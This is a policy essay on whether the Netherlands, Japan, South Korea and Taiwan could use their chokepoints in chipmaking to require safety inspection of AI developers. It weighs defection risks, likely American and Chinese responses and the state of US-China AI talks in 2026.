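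*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. If a non-member pursued dangerous research, members would jointly tighten these controls, then impose sanctions and embargoes, and eventually end all trade with it. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defence.

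The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's output and 20 percent of its population. Before then, no member would have to provoke a superpower. As the coalition grew, each superpower might see an advantage in joining it against the other. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold much of what AI developers need most, but the threshold counts only output and population. Together they have about 7 percent of the world's output and less than 3 percent of its population, so they would fall far short.

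*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that the United States gets lithography machines, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. It warns that using these supplies to apply pressure would invite a confrontation, and it favors making the dependence visible instead, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes a way to gain influence without withholding anything. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims about their AI systems, so countries with technical skill and ties to both, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, can offer testing and certification and help reconcile rival sets of rules. Both powers would have to trust the certifier, and they would be less likely to trust a country that had recently threatened to cut off their chips. South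 Korea may therefore have to choose between acting as a certifier and using its chip supply as leverage.

### How indispensability could get in the way

Suppliers earn more when AI grows faster. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and Dylan expects rising demand for computing power to make the company a key bottleneck and increase its revenue. SK Hynix is already making very large profits from the boom. A treaty that capped training would reduce the growth these companies expect, and their governments would share the loss, giving the countries whose help the treaty needed strong reasons to oppose it.

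This is an inference from their revenues, since there is no good evidence that ASML or SK Hynix has lobbied against limits on AI. It also depends on the rule. A cap on computing power would reduce purchases of memory and chipmaking machines, but an inspection need not, so suppliers should find safety testing much easier to accept.

A second problem is that using a chokepoint encourages customers to develop alternatives. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it an incentive to build a supply chain outside US control, which would make it harder to govern AI through chips. Liu gives an example involving two American allies. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by fostering its own producers.

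Barnett nevertheless recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain narrow. He and Sastry and colleagues could both be right, over different periods. If China cannot use its own EUV machines at scale until the late 2030s, controls will keep the chain narrow for about a decade and may leave the world with two chains after that. The second chain matters less to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years than to someone who wants rules that last for generations. New factories in friendly countries matter less than a second chain, because a TSMC plant in Japan or Arizona only gives inspectors one more site to visit in a country that would probably have to join an agreement anyway.

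Governments may also give up safety measures in return for other things. In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of Nvidia's H20 sales to China to the supply of magnets. If a safety agreement relied on chip controls for enforcement, a shortage of magnets could lead Washington to relax the controls and undo the agreement. A supplier that asked for both inspections and lower tariffs would run a similar risk, since Washington could offer the lower tariffs and refuse the inspections.

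Fear of a cutoff can push more countries into developing AI. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 was one warning of this risk. It covered foreign nationals, but according to Brookings the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend the models for everyone. Other governments were already investing in alternatives. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. South Korea subsidises several competing groups of developers, and in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres.

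Barnett argues that coordination would be harder if more countries developed advanced AI, because there would be more governments to satisfy. The Noetra cluster falls within his range for a leading training run, so a treaty would have to cover it. Inspectors could easily find the cluster, because Japan announced the project openly and is buying American processors for it. But negotiations would be harder, because Japan would have its own project to protect.

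### A joint condition from four suppliers

Together, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold most of the chokepoints in chipmaking, from EUV lithography to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. They could announce that they would supply only AI developers that let outside experts test new models before release and check the largest training runs.

Chip suppliers such as TSMC and SK Hynix sell little directly to AI developers. TSMC makes processors for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud providers, which rent them to developers. A requirement to admit inspectors would have to be passed down this chain in contracts. TSMC and SK Hynix would supply a chip designer only if it limited its processor sales to data centres that admitted inspectors.

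The four governments would also need to know where the chips ended up. Barnett suggests building chips that work only if they securely report their location, but that would not help track chips already in use. The definition of a covered chip would matter too. After the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker processors that American officials judged "nearly comparable" for training, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* recounts.

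The four governments would start from a better position than the Dutch had in their talks over ASML's older machines. In those talks, the United States wanted ASML to sell less and could impose the restriction itself if they failed. In this case, it would want foreign companies to keep selling, and American export law can stop TSMC from shipping a processor but cannot make it produce one. The United States would have to persuade the four governments or do without much of their countries' output.

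#### What each would gain and lose

The Netherlands would gain a say over AI systems that it does not build. It would risk little revenue at first, because many of ASML's largest customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, which would be part of the arrangement. But Dutch pressure would work slowly, since chip factories can keep using the machines they have. Washington could threaten the supply of light sources from Cymer in San Diego. It could also offer to drop the MATCH Act if the Dutch withdrew, which they might find harder to refuse.

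Restricting Japanese materials would have a faster effect because factories use them up. Japan would gain some control over a technology that it mostly buys from abroad. But it would be tempted to protect Rapidus, whose most likely customers are American chip designers, and might quietly exempt it. Noetra also depends on Nvidia processors, which gives Washington an easy way to respond.

South Korea could lose the most money if American developers refused inspection, because its memory makers are earning extraordinary profits from selling to them. Micron, their American rival, could sell to the uninspected developers at much higher prices, though it could not replace South Korean output for years. Seoul would gain influence over safety rules for systems that use its memory, but Washington could renew its threat of tariffs on other South Korean exports.

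Taiwan would have the most leverage, but it would also risk the most by using it. If a demand angered Washington, Taiwan could lose the protection that its chips are supposed to bring. But Taiwan would gain a place in an international arrangement, which Beijing usually manages to prevent. Beijing's opposition would also make it hard for the other three to sign a treaty with Taiwan, so Taipei might have to apply the condition through its own export rules.

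#### Would one defector ruin it?

When several countries sell the same thing, one defector can undo the others' restrictions, as Dutch planters did with Britain's rubber scheme. CSIS saw the same danger in the American export controls of 2022. China would probably have needed decades to replace American chipmaking equipment on its own, but with help from the Netherlands or Japan it could have recovered in as little as a year or two.

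The four suppliers mostly sell different products, and making an AI processor requires all of them. If South Korea gave in but Taiwan did not, uninspected developers would have plenty of memory but few processors to use it with. Samsung and Intel could make some processors, but not nearly enough at first. To restore the full supply quickly, Washington would have to win over several governments.

If each of the four had an 80 percent chance of giving in to American pressure, and each decided independently, the chance that all four would give in would be about 41 percent (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). But governments would watch one another. After one gave in, Washington could concentrate on the rest, and no country would want to be the last one holding out. Each would also be tempted from the beginning to leave the risk to the others. The chance of all four giving in is therefore probably well above 41 percent.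 The arrangement would also weaken if only some of them gave in, because the Netherlands alone could stop the supply of new machines but not the production of chips on existing ones.

#### American and Chinese replies

Brookings expects the United States to react even to a modest joint effort by middle powers to build their own AI capacity. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security relationships as leverage, or impose tariffs on chips. A demand to inspect American laboratories would provoke a stronger reaction. The four would be much stronger together in the chip industry than the Netherlands was alone, but they all rely on American military power, so they would still struggle to meet Dylan's condition of withstanding escalation.

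Washington might also forbid American companies to admit foreign inspectors. Even a willing developer could not comply then, and the dispute would be between governments. A milder response would be to have American officials do the inspections and share a summary. The four would probably be wise to accept this, since it would give them more safety testing than they have now at a much lower risk.

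China makes the scheme harder to defend. American controls already keep the best processors from Chinese developers, so the four would have little to withhold from them. The four would also need American consent to offer processors as a reward for accepting inspection. China might support inspections in California but refuse them on its own territory. If it disliked the scheme, it could slow export licences for gallium and rare earths, on which all four depend to some extent.

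American officials would therefore say that the condition slows down only the United States. This objection is serious, but how much it matters depends on how soon China could catch up. If Huawei's output of computing power remains a few percent of Nvidia's, short delays from inspections would not give China the lead, but a long cutoff might.

#### How long it would have to hold

A developer that refused inspection could keep using its existing chips, and it would get more out of them as its algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

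Suppose the developer's stock of chips would normally double every year, and that models become dangerous when its effective computing power, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, reaches 100 times today's level. Both figures are invented. Then

years to the dangerous level = ln 100 / ln(growth in chips × growth in efficiency)

A complete cutoff would hold the number of chips constant, so only efficiency would still grow.

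| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years with chips | Years without new chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.6 | 4.2 | 19 months |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| 60 times | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2 months |

If efficiency grows slowly, the four could delay the developer by about a year and a half, but only by holding out for more than four years. If it grows at the fastest rate, the delay would be two months. The calculation probably understates the delay, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a cutoff should also slow efficiency gains.

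The arrangement could succeed much sooner if developers competed with one another. After one year, a company that refused inspection would have half as many chips as a rival that accepted it, and after two years it would have a quarter as many. Most companies would probably accept inspection before then if their government allowed it. The condition therefore works much better on companies that fear their competitors than on a government that believes it is racing China.

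Rapid progress in AI would also strengthen the four's threats, because the United States would have less time to find replacements and could not build new chip factories and memory plants within a year or two. But *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* warns that a government that thought superintelligence was close might accept enormous losses to get there first, so the four should expect harsher punishment.

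The four would also need time to agree. The American and Dutch governments took about two years to settle rules for one company's older machines. If the four began talking only when the danger was obvious, they could easily finish too late. They would do better to decide in advance who inspects, what starts a cutoff and how they would share the losses. A published plan would give customers time to look for other suppliers, so the four would have good reason to promise to use it only for inspection.

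### What has happened in practice

Governments already use the narrow chip supply chain to deny chips to rivals, but not to enforce safety rules. American controls on chip sales to China include no offer to supply Chinese developers that accept safety tests.

#### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI safety throughout 2026. At their Beijing summit in May they agreed to start a new round of talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities.

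In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed both trade and AI in one meeting with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

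*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Neither passage mentions chips, minerals or any supplier country. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests they saw the incident channel partly as a hotline.

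On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

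The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

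There is no evidence that either government offered or withheld chips or rare earths to get any of these commitments. The new American chip rule, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, did not stop the presidents from talking about AI. The safety talks may be separate from the trade dispute, or they may require so little of either side that neither gains by delaying them. The commitments published so far fit both explanations.

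Mutual dependence may have helped indirectly. The presidents met three times in a year partly because they had a trade truce to manage, and those meetings gave them chances to discuss AI. No official has said that the incident channel came about this way.

The evidence is somewhat better that an advantage makes a government less willing to accept limits. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead in AI. Chip controls help maintain that lead, but his remark was about the lead itself, and he might have said the same if American companies had got ahead without controls.

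#### The supplier countries

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no part in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. There is no sign that any of them has asked to join it in return for continued supplies, or has made inspection a condition of selling chips, memory or machines.

There is no sign of such bargaining at international AI summits either. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their most powerful models. Samsung was one of them, but it signed as an AI developer, and the promises set no conditions on its sales of memory chips to other companies. At the 2025 summit in Paris, according to Tran, US Vice President J.D. Vance emphasised guardrails but avoided commitments to make algorithms more transparent. Nothing in the public record suggests that a supplier country tried to change his position by bringing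 up its supply of lithography machines or memory chips.

The suppliers meet in Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the group's founding declaration called "trustworthy" systems essential to mutual security and prosperity. Because the declaration is about supply chains, "trustworthy" may refer to safety from Chinese interference as much as to safe AI. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* notes that the declaration is not binding, and Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* listed Taiwan as invited but not yet a signatory.

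Suppliers could still use Pax Silica to discuss safety conditions, since most of the necessary governments already attend. But Brookings points to a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling countries that signing the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The letter was aimed at a new AI organisation led by China, and Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it. Its wording is broad enough to also cover an agreement among Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to demand inspections of American AI developers.
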